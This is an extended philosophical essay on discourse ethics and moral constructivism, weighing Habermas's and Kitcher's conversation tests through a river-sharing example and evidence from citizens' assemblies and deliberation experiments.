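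Advocates can therefore make living people pay more attention to those who are absent, but they do not give the absent any control over what is said for them. A defender of the conversation test has to decide whether that is enough. If she insists that every affected party must accept a norm in person, no rule about the river could be correct, because the unborn, the baby and the otters cannot accept anything. If she leaves them out, the living adults may agree to ruin them. Any version of the test that covers these parties accepts some substitute for participation, whether an advocate or the other participants' attempt to imagine what the absent could accept. A defender of such a version can no longer reject every substitute on the ground that only the affected party's own yes or no counts. This does not settle whether a substitute is acceptable for a fisher, who can speak for herself, or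 whether an AI system could be a substitute.

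## Does the conversation's verdict make a norm right, or only indicate that it is?

Suppose everyone in the valley accepts a guaranteed minimum flow of six units, after a conversation that met every condition Habermas or Kitcher could ask for. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. A fisher can ask a similar question about the valley's verdict. People may have accepted the guarantee because it was already right, in which case their verdict is only evidence that it is right. Or the guarantee may be right partly because they accepted it, in which case the verdict is constitutive. She can trust the verdict either way, but the answer affects what she could say against a verdict that horrified her.

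### Habermas on truth and rightness

Habermas thinks that agreement helps to make a norm valid but can only indicate that a factual statement is true. The fish would need six units even if hydrologists agreed otherwise. Norms, however, belong to what he calls the social world, the network of relationships that people regard as legitimate, which would not exist without their beliefs, intentions and practices. In a later essay, "Rightness versus Truth", he holds that moral rightness is only acceptability under ideal conditions, whereas a true statement must also fit a world that does not depend on anyone's acceptance.

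The valley still cannot make a norm right simply by agreeing to it, because an ideally acceptable norm has to withstand objections that nobody has yet raised. Participants also cannot choose the moral point of view, which for Habermas lies in the structure of argument itself. Within that structure they both discover and construct norms. Their agreement expresses a fallible judgment that a norm deserves recognition, and also their freedom, because they themselves make the norms they have to obey.

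The philosopher Cristina Lafont (2002) remarks that hardly anyone questions whether Kantian moral theory has to be constructivist, and so opposed to realism. Against Habermas, she argues that participants must suppose there is something to get right. When a fisher tells a farmer that he is mistaken about the diversion rule, the fisher thinks he has overlooked something; she is not predicting how the meeting will end. If rightness were only what everyone would accept, it would be unclear what they were trying to find out.

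McMahon's criticism of joint judgments adds to the difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McMahon argues that if a norm's validity depends on a collective judgment, each participant has to suspend judgment until all the others have given theirs. She then has no reason to judge the norm from her own perspective, and if everyone waits, nobody can give a judgment first.

Habermas can reply that participants can be right or wrong about whether a norm is equally in everyone's interest. But this fact seems to hold whether or not they agree on it, as Lafont's objection requires. His best defence is that people's interests are not fully settled before they talk. A fisher may discover that she cares more about her children staying in the valley than about the size of her catch, and the norm that serves everyone equally may change as a result. This is plausible for a choice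 between six units and seven, but much less plausible for a rule that let farmers drown fishers, which would be against the fishers' interests even before they talked.

### Kitcher as a pure proceduralist

Habermas tries to explain what makes a norm valid, while Kitcher tries to explain what makes a moral change progressive. Lane's *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* interprets Kitcher as holding that the procedure alone makes a change progressive. This interpretation fits Kitcher's definition of progress as lasting justification, which doesn't mention any further goal that a change should bring closer. Kitcher also explains moral truth through progressive change, counting a moral statement as true if people would keep the corresponding rule through an endless series of such changes.

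Lane sees several attractions in such a view. People could follow it without first knowing the ultimate goals of morality. Historians could explain why some reform movements succeeded by how closely they followed the right procedure. The view also fits a scientific picture of the world better than the idea that history is moving towards a moral destination. Lane suggests identifying the procedure by studying the clearest cases of moral progress, much as philosophers of science study successful research.

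The suggestion assumes that abolitionists, feminists and campaigners for gay rights all followed rough versions of one procedure. Lane admits that their methods may have had little in common, that they may have discovered moral facts after all, or that causes unrelated to morality may explain what they achieved. Woolman's case gives the suggestion little support, because the conversation he started left out the people he wanted to free.

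### Do the reasons do all the work?

A fisher refuses the diversion rule because she would lose her livelihood under it. One could object that this loss is also what makes the rule wrong, and that her refusal adds nothing. Scanlon faces the same objection. On his view, torture is wrong because people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. But they would reject such a principle because of what torture does to its victims, and his critics think this alone is enough to make torture wrong.

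His defenders answer that harm alone is not enough to determine whether an act is wrong. If the fisher lost her living because a rival built a better boat, her loss would be just as great, but the rival could justify what he had done, since she was free to build a better boat too. The farmers cannot justify the diversion to her. On this view, that is why the diversion is wrong, and her loss explains why they cannot justify it.

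Habermas could use the same answer, but it gives him only part of what he wants. It makes wrongness depend on whether the farmers have a good enough reason to offer her, and a thoughtful outsider might be able to judge that before anyone accepts or refuses anything.

Acceptance matters more when the reasons for different norms are equally good. Suppose everyone has heard the cases for six units and for seven, and neither is stronger. If the participants settle on six, only their acceptance could make six the right guarantee for them. Similarly, a fisher may have equally good reasons to sell her boat to either of two buyers, and her consent to a sale determines which of them owns it. The constitutive reading is therefore quite plausible for arrangements that reasonable people could settle in different ways. It is hard to believe about cruelty, where the reasons alone seem to be enough.

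### Is the test circular?

Participants in the conversation must treat one another as equals, listen to everyone and, in Kitcher's version, feel sympathy. These look like moral requirements. If norms are right only because an ideal conversation would endorse them, a critic can ask what makes these requirements right. A defender who answers that an ideal conversation would endorse them argues in a circle, because she used them to define an ideal conversation. If she says they are right whether or not such a conversation would endorse them, then at least some of morality does not depend on a verdict.

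Rawls's theory has a similar structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, he builds judgments about fairness, freedom and equality into his imagined choice. This does little harm to his later theory, because he addresses citizens of liberal societies who already accept those judgments and want to know what follows from them. It would do more harm to a theory that claimed to explain all of morality. Habermas tried to avoid the problem by taking his conditions from the practice of argument, but he needs further premises to derive a moral principle from them.

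Kitcher might hope to avoid it by starting from a problem that people had before they had any morality. Buchanan argues that Kitcher describes this problem in two ways. Sometimes the task of ethics is to remedy altruism failures because they lead to costly conflict, and sometimes it is simply to remedy them. The two tasks diverged once people lost the equal bargaining power of the early bands. Avoiding conflict is a non-moral aim, but it does not require anyone to respond to the powerless. Responding to everyone for its own sake does require this, but Buchanan thinks that aim already looks like a moral commitment.

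Kitcher answers by offering his method and his ideal of an equal chance of a worthwhile life as a package, in which each has to support the other. He compares this to Rawls's procedure of adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit together. Such a circle need not be a fault, because people also check their eyes and their instruments against each other, and they would notice if the two kept disagreeing.

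But other circular justifications may be just as coherent. The founding families might believe that the river exists for their benefit and that only their descendants may discuss it. They would endorse this ideal in their discussions, and the ideal would in turn support limiting those discussions to descendants. This looks like the rival package that Kitcher thinks is so hard to find, since the families can use descent to decide whose wishes count. He would have to say that they have abandoned the problem that ethics exists to solve, and then answer Buchanan's question about what that problem is.

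Even if Kitcher's package were the only coherent one, that would give people a reason to believe in equality without showing that equality is right because a conversation endorses it. A defender of the constitutive reading does better to admit that equal regard is a starting point and claim only that the conversation's verdict makes other norms right. The theory would then no longer explain all of morality by agreement, but it would be much easier to defend.

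### Is there a single verdict?

Nobody will ever hold the ideal conversation, so its verdict is whatever people would say if they did, and there may be no fact about what that is. A farmer could become more sympathetic by working for a season on a fishing boat or by nursing a sick fisher, and the two experiences might lead him to accept different rules. The order in which people speak could also matter, since a compromise proposed early may stop the others from looking for a better one.

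If nothing determines what people would accept, then on the evidential reading we only lack evidence about whether the norm is right. The diversion rule could still be right or wrong, just as a defendant is guilty or innocent even if no witness saw the crime. On the constitutive reading, nothing would determine whether the norm is right.

A defender can reduce this problem by calling a norm right if people would accept it in every possible ideal conversation, wrong if they would accept it in none, and neither if they would accept it in only some. In the last case, people may choose by any fair method. The original diversion rule would probably be wrong on this definition, because it is hard to see how anyone could justify it to the fishers. The choice between six units and seven might have no correct answer, which fits Kitcher's view that some moral statements are neither true nor false.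 But nobody can survey all the possible conversations, so nobody knows how many moral questions would have no answer.

Kitcher also requires true moral rules to survive an endless series of changes. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, argue that this series may never converge. Scientists can expect their theories to converge because the fundamental laws of nature presumably stay the same, but the conditions in which people need moral rules change. If two people have only enough food for one, sharing it equally could kill both. At the other extreme, a source of unlimited energy might end scarcity, so that altruism failures no longer did any noticeable harm. Kitcher's rules would then have nothing to remedy, but most people would still think the rules were right.

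Kitcher replies that some needs are permanent. People will need honesty for as long as they communicate, so he expects a rule against lying to survive, at least in a vague form. He could also build the circumstances into a rule, by requiring people to share when there is enough for everyone. That rule would not apply to two people who are starving, so their case would not be an exception to it. Both replies seem right for a small number of very general norms, which are the only ones Kitcher confidently expects to be true.

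Braddock and Rosenberg explain that realists about science say theories converge because the facts make them true. If moral rules converged, Kitcher could explain this by lasting human needs, without adding that the rules people keep correspond to moral facts. But a realist may reply that facts about what people need are what make those rules right.

### People who do not complain

Kitcher's inquiries begin with complaints. Suppose the seasonal workers have grown up believing that the river is the farmers' business and that people like them should not expect a say in it. They resent nothing, so farmers who sincerely listen for complaints hear none. Kitcher calls this false consciousness. He defines it as occurring when a society's morality reserves some ideals of how to live for one group, although members of another group could also benefit from pursuing them, and at least some of those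 members accept that such lives are not for them. In the extreme case, everybody accepts this.

Kitcher's main example is the position of women. He argues that a long habit of deferring to men's moral authority kept many women from protesting, and he points out that sympathetic men could then conclude that nothing was wrong. He therefore wants societies to hold their periodic reviews "even in the absence of challenges".

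Lane argues that a pure proceduralist cannot justify this remedy. He first sets aside cases the conversation can already handle. If some of the workers protest and nobody listens, the problem is exclusion. If everyone believes that the arrangement is natural, or that whatever suits the farmers suits the valley, they have made a factual mistake that better information will correct. Better information will also correct a belief that confirms itself. For example, the farmers may think the workers know too little about the river to discuss it, when the workers know little because the farmers never tell them anything.

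In the difficult case, everyone has the facts, including how they came to their beliefs, and still accepts the restriction. Kitcher wants to say that the workers' acceptance is suspect because they learned it from people who had authority over them. Lane replies that a belief with a bad origin may still be one that people would have formed in complete freedom. A realist could say that deference is an unreliable way of finding moral truths, but a pure proceduralist does not believe in moral truths independent of the procedure. The proceduralist could condemn the way the workers were brought up, but that would not condemn the belief itself.

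Lane says Kitcher can either admit that nobody does wrong by leaving things as they are when nobody sees a problem, or appeal to a standard outside the conversation and stop being a pure proceduralist. Lane recommends the first option because he thinks people almost never realise something is morally wrong unless somebody tells them. He adds that perhaps we condemn people of the past for failing to make certain changes only because those changes have since become our standard examples of progress.

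Kitcher has a better reply than Lane allows. The residents know that their past conversations were far from ideal. If the standard is what people would accept in an ideal conversation, the restriction may already fail it, even though nobody has complained. The residents then have reason to check the restriction without assuming they will find a fault, just as they have reason to inspect a bridge that nobody has reported as unsafe.

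For this reply to work, participants in the ideal conversation must consider the workers' position whether or not anyone raises it, so complaints cannot be the only way to start an inquiry. There must also be a fact about what the workers would accept if they had not learned to expect so little. But different upbringings would have given them different ambitions, and it is hard to say which of these should count as theirs in an ideal conversation. The reply is strongest if the workers would object after almost any upbringing but their own.

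### Why should the procedure matter?

Lane's second challenge to the pure proceduralist is to explain why moral progress matters. Putting his books in alphabetical order wouldn't count as moral progress, because it hardly matters, whereas the abolition of slavery mattered enormously. Someone with an independent standard can say that abolition mattered because it ended a terrible injustice. A pure proceduralist can appeal only to the procedure, and so has to explain why coming out of a certain kind of conversation should make a change matter.

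Kitcher could begin with a need that people will always have, the need to overcome the limits of human altruism, and argue that the procedure matters because it serves that need. But Lane reads him as saying that our ancestors first wanted to overcome those limits because the resulting conflicts were unpleasant. Morality would then matter as a condition of everything else people care about, since their plans go better in a society that settles disputes well. Lane objects that this replaces morality with prudence. He thinks Woolman came to see the sale of a woman as wrong, rather than as a failure of altruism.

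Kitcher can answer that people who ask what matters "in itself" have misunderstood the problem of how to live, and that it is better to ask what will always serve human needs. Lane thinks that this begs the question, because the new question is better only for someone who already believes that morality is about satisfying people's wishes. He adds that someone could accept Kitcher's whole account of how ethics began and still sensibly wonder whether morality has some further point. Kitcher's strongest response, in a passage that Braddock and Rosenberg quote, is that his account and those of his critics are "on a par" in explaining the authority of ethics. A realist who says that slavery violates an independent moral fact also faces the question of why anyone should care about that fact.

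Lane considers it an open question whether pure proceduralism can succeed. He suggests that people might create moral facts by taking part in a joint project, as they create facts about money and marriage. Such facts are objective in the sense that a person can be wrong about how much money she has. But slaveholders also had a joint project, through which they made it a legal fact that some people were property. If moral facts arise in the same way, a pure proceduralist needs to explain why that project did not make slavery right. The proceduralist would probably point to the people it excluded, but he would then be relying on the equal regard that he had to assume earlier.

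### The evidential reading

Several of these problems disappear if the verdict is only evidence. The reasons alone can then make a norm right, and the conversation is a way of finding and testing them. Equality and sympathy are useful because frightened people withhold information and unsympathetic people ignore it, but they don't have to be the source of morality. A norm may still be right or wrong even if an ideal conversation has no single verdict on it. The valley should review the position of workers who never complain, because someone can suffer a wrong without recognising it.

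If the verdict only indicates that a norm is right, defenders of this view have to say what the verdict is evidence of. A utilitarian can say that it indicates which norm produces the most well-being. A realist can appeal to independent moral facts. Someone closer to Habermas could say that a norm is right if it really is equally in everyone's interest. Each of them needs a standard that applies before the conversation starts, and Habermas and Kitcher turned to conversation partly to do without such a standard. Kitcher would also ask how people could know about moral facts. Braddock and Rosenberg reply that he has not shown why realists have to explain this before anyone may believe them.

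There must also be some reason to think that the conversation is good evidence. People trust a thermometer because they have checked it against other thermometers. In the same way, they can check moral conversations against the few moral judgments they are sure of, such as the wrongness of slavery, and then rely on similar conversations in harder cases. This is reasonable, but it makes the conversation's verdict one piece of evidence among others. How good that evidence is also depends on what makes a norm right. If the right norm were the one that maximised well-being, unanimous acceptance might be poor evidence, because one fisher could block a rule that helped thousands of people.

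The earlier objections give some support to a mixed view. An independent standard might rule out drowning or enslaving people, while agreement makes one of the remaining arrangements right for the people who have to live with it. This fits the river case well. Diverting so much water that the fishers are ruined seems wrong whatever anyone says, but the choice between six units and seven seems to be the residents' own. The mixed view still requires the independent standard for the most serious wrongs.

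### A monstrous verdict

Suppose that everyone in the valley, including the seasonal workers, accepts a rule that the workers' children must work for the farmers without pay for the rest of their lives. The likeliest explanation is that the conversation was defective, and this should be considered before asking whether the verdict makes the rule right. The workers may owe the farmers money, or they may believe that their children could never live any other way. The children had no effective say. Defenders of both readings would look for such faults and would almost certainly find them.

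The two views diverge if every check finds no problem. Someone who treats the verdict as evidence can weigh it against her other evidence. She may become a little less sure of her own view, but she can still conclude that the participants were wrong, because the rule enslaves children and no agreement changes that. She would have to accept the verdict only if she believed that an ideal conversation could never reach a wrong one.

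A defender of the constitutive reading cannot say that the participants made a mistake. She can accept that the rule is right, which few people would do, or she can deny that such a verdict is possible, because people who truly cared about the children would never agree to it. That is a reasonable prediction, but Lane points out that a pure proceduralist is not entitled to reject an outcome just because he finds it distasteful. If she treats every monstrous verdict as proof that the conversation was not ideal, she is using her own moral convictions to decide which conversations count as ideal.

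Habermas can also appeal to future objections, which an ideally acceptable norm must survive. A worker's daughter who grows up under the rule may reject it, and unless the others can give her a reason she could accept, her refusal shows that the rule was never valid. But if she grows up content with it, he has no objection left to cite, while someone with an independent standard can still say that the people of the valley have wronged her.

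## What happens when affected people actually deliberate?

Governments and researchers have brought together people who disagree, given them information and asked them to talk, though nobody has held an ideal conversation. In a *citizens' assembly*, members drawn largely by lot hear evidence over several weekends and then vote on recommendations. In a *deliberative poll*, a random sample talks for a few days without making a joint decision, and researchers ask each person the same questions before and after.

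Kitcher sees such meetings as a way to put his method into practice. Justice Everywhere reports that he called the French Citizens' Convention for Climate a good start and would like similar groups to meet all over the world and then talk to one another. The meetings held so far provide some evidence about whether people change their minds, come to understand their opponents and reach an answer everyone accepts, although the organisers were not testing Kitcher's theory or Habermas's.

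### Three meetings

Ireland's constitution used to give a pregnant woman and the unborn an equal right to life, in a clause called the Eighth Amendment. Parliament asked a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly chosen members to consider it. The members questioned legal and medical experts (Council of Europe) and met over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017 (Citizens' Assembly, *Member Reflective Exercise*, 2017). They voted by 79 to 12 against keeping the clause in full (The Irish Times, *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion*), and 64% voted for access to abortion on request (The University Times, *Citizens Assembly Overwhelming Endorses Dramatic Increase in Abortion Access*, 2017). In December 2017 a committee of the Irish parliament concluded that the clause should be removed (Oireachtas, 2017), and voters repealed it in a referendum in May 2018.

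President Emmanuel Macron announced the French convention in 2019, after months of protest that had begun partly over a planned rise in the carbon tax. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022), who observed the convention from the inside, describe it in *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy*. The organisers generated 300,000 phone numbers, reached 11,400 people and filled quotas for age, gender, education, region and occupation from those willing to come. 159 people officially took part. Over seven sessions, they looked for fair ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. They questioned experts and worked in five groups on topics such as housing and transport, and lawyers helped them with the drafting.

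The convention adopted 149 measures. Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected three of them within about a week. The government put many of the others, in altered form, into a bill that it expected to achieve between half and two-thirds of the target. Parliament passed the resulting law in July 2021. The convention's members gave the government's follow-up an average mark of 3.3 out of ten.

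The third meeting, America in One Room, was a deliberative poll held in Dallas over a long weekend in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that 526 registered voters came, while a control group of 844 stayed at home and answered essentially the same questionnaire. The participants discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in moderated groups of about 13. They read arguments for and against every proposal, questioned experts who disagreed with one another, and gave their final opinions in confidence.

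### Do people change their minds?

The American study has the best evidence on this because it had a control group. Republicans and Democrats were deeply split on 26 of the proposals. After the weekend, the two parties were closer on 22 of these, while the control group had hardly moved. The share of Republicans who wanted the country to accept fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government-funded bond fell from 62% to 21%, and support for a national minimum wage of $15 an hour fell from 82% to 59%. Democrats worried about the cost of some proposals and about imposing a single wage on places with very different conditions.

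The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that discussion tends to push people further towards the side they already favour, because they mostly hear arguments for it. Fishkin and colleagues think their design prevented this by giving every group balanced material and a mix of participants. They also cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who received the information but did not join the discussion changed their opinions little or not at all. This suggests that discussion affects opinions in a way that reading alone does not, as Habermas and Kitcher would both expect.

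It does not show that the better reasons changed people's minds. The confidential questionnaire makes it less likely that people were going along with their group, but it can't show whether a Republican changed his mind about refugees because of an argument or because he liked the person making it. Kitcher could welcome either explanation, as long as the man had come to care about what refugees need, but Habermas could accept only a change brought about by the argument.

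In France, opinion on a carbon tax shifted after an interruption that contained little argument. In the first session, 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey supported a higher tax. In the second, a few members angrily interrupted a discussion between economists about the tax, saying they had not come to make up for the government's failures. According to Giraudet and colleagues, nobody raised the issue again. By the last session, 57% of those voting favoured a five-year moratorium on discussing an increase. The members who interrupted may have been right, since the tax had already helped to cause a national crisis. But the others never properly heard the case for the tax, so their later opinion is weak evidence of what they would have thought after a full discussion.

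The Irish vote may owe less to deliberation than it seems. In an Irish Times poll published a month earlier, only 16% of the public wanted to keep the Eighth Amendment as it was, close to the 13% of assembly votes for keeping it in full. Without a survey of the members before they met, and a control group, it is hard to know how many changed their minds.

Fishkin and colleagues also found in later surveys that part of the effect of the Dallas weekend had worn off, although the participants' voting intentions still differed sharply from the control group's more than a year later. PolicyEd (2022), an educational website, suggests a fuller reversal when it asks readers why the participants "ultimately went back to their old views". This fading matters a good deal for Kitcher, who ties progress to changes that last. But the participants went home to their usual friends and news rather than to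 more good conversation. If a farmer accepts a minimum flow after hearing the fishers and drops the idea after a winter among other farmers, his later view is not obviously the better one.

### Do they understand their opponents better?

Participants in Dallas came to like their opponents more. Researchers asked them to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer", where a higher number means a warmer feeling. Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings barely changed. People who had started with the most extreme opinions warmed the most, though they also had the most room to do so. After the weekend, both sides still felt far colder towards the other party than towards their own, which Democrats rated at 74 and Republicans at 66.

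A thermometer rating measures how much participants like other people, but Kitcher's participants have to know what others want and how a rule would affect them. Larry Diamond, one of the organisers, told Stanford News that conservative professionals had talked with homeless people and that participants had developed empathy. This is closer to what Kitcher has in mind, but it is an organiser's impression. After a deliberative poll in Northern Ireland, which Fishkin and colleagues mention, Protestants and Catholics each saw the other community as more trustworthy and more "open to reason". This finding is closer to Habermas's concern, because people who see their opponents this way have more cause to offer them reasons, whether or not they understand them.

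### Do they all accept the result?

None of the three meetings reached a unanimous answer to its main question, and the American meeting did not seek one. In Ireland, support varied with the grounds for an abortion. IBTimes UK's *Citizen's Assembly votes overwhelmingly to liberalise Ireland's abortion laws* reported 80% support for abortion where the foetus had an abnormality unlikely to cause death and 72% on socio-economic grounds. Members had heated exchanges during the voting weekend, and the chair, the judge Mary Laffoy, called the day "fraught" and promised to include dissenting views in her report. A member who thought that abortion kills a person had taken part in a long and careful discussion but had not accepted the result.

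The French convention came much closer to consensus. Its members voted on 44 blocks of proposals and approved all but one, most of them by between 85% and 100%. Giraudet and colleagues give reasons for caution about this result. Members could not reject a single measure without rejecting the whole block that contained it. Each had helped to draft only about a fifth of the measures and mostly trusted the other groups' work. The facilitators also steered away from conflict. Agreement was weaker on two proposals that many members thought might damage the convention's credibility. They rejected a 28-hour working week, and only 60% supported a lower speed limit on motorways.

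Principle (U) requires that people could accept a norm because of its effects on everyone. A member who approves a block because they trust the group that studied it may not know those effects, though such trust is often sensible. In the valley, a farmer who approved a minimum flow because the water committee seemed competent might withdraw his support in the first dry summer.

People may also agree on what is at issue without agreeing on the answer. The political scientists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer call this *meta-consensus* and distinguish three forms of it. People may recognise one another's values as legitimate even if they rank them differently, accept that a disputed factual belief is credible, or agree on which options are worth considering. The Irish assembly's procedure depended on the third form. *Fifth Meeting of the Citizens' Assembly on the Eighth Amendment* (2017) describes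 how members had to agree on the issues and the exact wording of the ballots before they voted.

Meta-consensus would be a real achievement in the valley. The farmers would admit that the fishers' security matters, the fishers would admit that a farm needs water, and both would see that the choice was between six units and seven. They could then vote or compromise without anyone feeling ignored. But meta-consensus would not settle which guarantee was right by Habermas's standard or Kitcher's. Kitcher has participants who still disagree compare their schemes of balancing, and they would at least know what to compare.

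### Who does the talking?

Habermas wants everyone to have an equal chance to speak. The political scientist Lynn Sanders, in *Against Deliberation* (1997), argued that people can lack this chance even when nobody stops them from talking, because those with more status speak more and others take them more seriously. She also objected that a demand for calm, general arguments makes it easy to dismiss people who are angry or who speak from their own experience. The philosopher Iris Marion Young similarly argued that the supposedly neutral style of deliberation, dispassionate and orderly, is the style of educated and privileged people, and that others may have good reasons but express them differently.

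In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) tested part of this criticism. They assigned 470 people to 94 groups of five, each with zero to five women. Each group had to choose a just rule for redistributing money that its members would later earn. About half of the groups decided by majority, and the rest had to be unanimous. The researchers recorded each person separately and measured how long everyone spoke. An equal share would be 20% of the group's speaking time.

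| Women in the group | Majority rule: average woman | Majority rule: average man | Unanimity: average woman | Unanimity: average man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| **2** | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| **3** | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| **4** | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke for little more than half as long as the average man in her group. When the group had to be unanimous, she spoke for close to an equal share of the time. But unanimity also helped a lone man, who spoke far more than any of the four women with him. Karpowitz and colleagues think that a group that needs everyone's consent tries harder to include whoever is in the minority, and that women in this position use the opportunity to reach an equal share of speaking time, while men use it to exceed theirs. Differences between men's and women's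 views on redistribution did not explain the pattern.

People who spoke more also seemed more influential to the others. Afterwards, each participant named their group's most influential member. In groups with one or two women, a woman was named most often 13% of the time under majority rule and 25% under unanimity. Ignoring ties, the figure would have been about 28% if every member had been equally likely to come first. No lone woman came first under majority rule. In a further analysis, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant found in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation* that when women were few and the group decided by majority rule, others tended to interrupt them in negative ways, and the women then saw themselves as less influential too.

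These results matter for any theory that requires everyone's acceptance, because unanimity is the closest real decision rule to that requirement. A right to refuse seems to get some people a better hearing, but not necessarily an equal one. The evidence is limited because each combination of rule and gender had only six to ten groups, all the participants were white and non-Hispanic, and no moderator was present. The experiment measured who spoke, so it supports Sanders's claim about unequal voice but does not show that norms of calm argument caused the inequality.

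One reply from defenders of deliberation is that a good facilitator can draw out quiet people and restrain talkative ones. That is plausible, but Karpowitz and colleagues note that moderators usually try to get every opinion aired, which is different from giving everyone equal time. In the French convention, members sometimes interrupted one another, and the facilitators let them.

Sanders recommended *testimony*, in which people tell others what their lives are like without having to turn it into a general argument, and Young defended storytelling. The Irish assembly heard such testimony. According to the Irish Examiner's *Citizens Assembly makes historic call to legisltate for abortion*, Laffoy specially thanked the women who had come to describe how the abortion laws had affected them. Habermas's rules for discourse also allow testimony. A seasonal worker who describes a month without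 wages has given the farmers a reason, even if she draws no conclusion from it. But witnesses usually leave after speaking and take no part in the members' decision.

A third reply is that people with less power should sometimes meet separately. The experiment supports this, since women spoke longest in groups made up only of women. In the valley, the seasonal workers could work out together what they wanted before they faced the farmers. Sunstein's warning applies, though, because a group that hears only its own side may become more extreme. The workers would still have to join the others afterwards, and the farmers would have to hear them out.

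### A sample is not everyone

A sample leaves out some of the people affected. If the valley drew 26 people by lot in exact proportion to its population, it would get 20 farmers, five fishers and one seasonal worker. This is fair if the 26 are going to vote as the whole valley would, but the worker would be alone among people who mostly stood to gain from the diversion. The organisers could invite more fishers and workers than their numbers justify, which does no harm in a conversation that isn't decided by vote. Even so, a worker who accepts a rule doesn't accept it on behalf of the other 19 workers, who may know things about the farmers that she doesn't.

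The French members were aware of this difficulty. When researchers asked in the first session how they saw their role, 36% said they would speak for themselves and only 19% for the wider public. Volunteers also differ from people who refuse, and these volunteers were more worried about the environment than the French public. In a national survey, 74% of those who had heard of the convention doubted that its members were representative, although more than 65% of all respondents supported each of the measures proposed for a referendum.

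The members could have asked for a public vote on their technical proposals, but a clear majority decided against it. Some feared that people would vote on Macron rather than on the proposals, and some thought the public had not learned what the members had. Giraudet and colleagues report that in Ireland, voters agreed with the assembly in two of the three referendums that followed citizens' assemblies, and rejected the assembly's recommendation in the other.

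The organisers in Dallas selected participants only from registered voters, so no undocumented immigrants attended, although the meeting discussed whether to make them leave the country. Many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances, and the groups did discuss their situation. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to return fell from 79% to 40%. But if participants misdescribed how undocumented immigrants lived or what they would accept, no undocumented immigrant was there to correct them.

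## Must the people affected take part themselves?

On Habermas's view, the participants in Dallas could not have settled which rules were right for undocumented immigrants unless those immigrants took part in the discussion. In his 1983 essay on discourse ethics, he calls for a real process of argument in which the people concerned work together. The philosopher Thomas McCarthy, in his introduction to Habermas's *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1990), writes that arguments a theorist plays out in his own mind are "no substitute for real discourse". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an earlier passage by McCarthy, which Habermas adopted, on how this changes Kant's test. Someone who wants to know whether a rule is right has to submit it to everybody for testing, instead of asking whether she could will it as a law for everybody.

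The wording of (D) is less definite. In 1983 it covered norms that "meet (or could meet)" with everyone's approval, and the two verbs lead to different theories. If valid norms must actually meet with approval, the valley had no valid norm against drowning fishers until all 520 residents had discussed and agreed to one. If approval only has to be possible, the norm against drowning fishers was valid all along. Habermas kept only "could" in the later version.

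He can still ask for a real argument, because (D) is about which norms can *claim* validity. Perhaps a norm can be valid before anyone discusses it, even though nobody is yet entitled to claim that it is. Participation would then be necessary for justifying a norm, but not for the norm to be correct. Even this requirement may have exceptions, since he also writes that his test puts a greater "burden of justification" on a person who judges alone, which suggests that judging alone is sometimes allowed.

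Christopher McMahon's objection to joint judgments applied to a strong reading of (U). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also describes a weak reading, in which each person judges independently whether a norm serves everyone, and the norm passes if their judgments agree. A fisher could then decide at home, and anyone who could predict her answer would not need a meeting. So if the fishers have to attend, the reason must lie outside the wording of (D). Habermas and philosophers close to him have offered four such reasons.

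### People know their own interests best

1. Whether a norm is correct depends on what it would do to everyone's interests.
2. People usually know their own interests better than others do, and others tend to distort them.
3. Therefore anyone who judges a norm without hearing the people it affects is likely to make mistakes.

Habermas uses this evidential argument in the 1983 essay, where he says that nothing protects a person's interests from distortion better than her own participation. A farmer may sincerely believe that the fishers would be glad of an easier job. A fisher who is present can tell him he is wrong, and can correct him again if he later misquotes her.

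The conversation works only if people can say what they want. A chapter in *Deepening Democracy* argues that participants cannot understand themselves or one another, or settle many conflicts justly, unless they can express their narrow self-interest fairly accurately. A seasonal worker who has learned to speak only of what is good for the valley may never mention that she needs a winter wage.

The argument is also weaker when there is other good evidence. A doctor who has treated the fishing families for decades, for example, may know things about their health that they would rather not believe. And the argument supports only hearing the fishers as witnesses, who do not have to accept the verdict, whereas Habermas requires the agreement of everyone affected.

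### Interests change in the conversation

1. The interests that count are the ones people would have, as they would describe them, after hearing one another.
2. Nothing fixes those interests and descriptions before people talk.
3. Therefore nobody can work out the verdict in advance from what people want now.

Benhabib argues in *Situating the Self* (1992) that we cannot know another person as a particular individual without hearing her voice. Habermas argues that people interpret their needs through cultural values, which they share with others and so cannot revise alone. He therefore wants participants to work together to revise how they describe themselves and one another.

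The fisher might discover during the conversation that she cares more about her children staying in the valley than about her catch. Money would then seem a poor remedy, and a shorter season of diversion a better one. If the council had only surveyed her beforehand, it would have learned just about the catch.

But she probably had this concern before the meeting, and somebody who knew her well enough might have foreseen what she would say. If the second premise means only that such things are very hard to predict, the argument is evidential, like the one about knowledge.

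Participation is constitutive if there is sometimes no fact about what a person would want until somebody raises the matter with her, and this does seem to happen. The fisher may never have considered whether she prefers a modest catch every year or a large one in most years and none in a few. She could reasonably come to either view, depending on whom she talked to. Her choice, which only a real conversation could produce, might then decide between guaranteeing six units and guaranteeing seven. It would not affect the original diversion rule, which takes her livelihood whichever pattern she prefers.

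### People can demand an answer

1. A norm tells people what they must do or what they must put up with.
2. Whoever makes such a demand of a person owes her a justification that she can question and answer.
3. Nobody can pay this debt by justifying the norm to somebody else, or to an imagined version of her.
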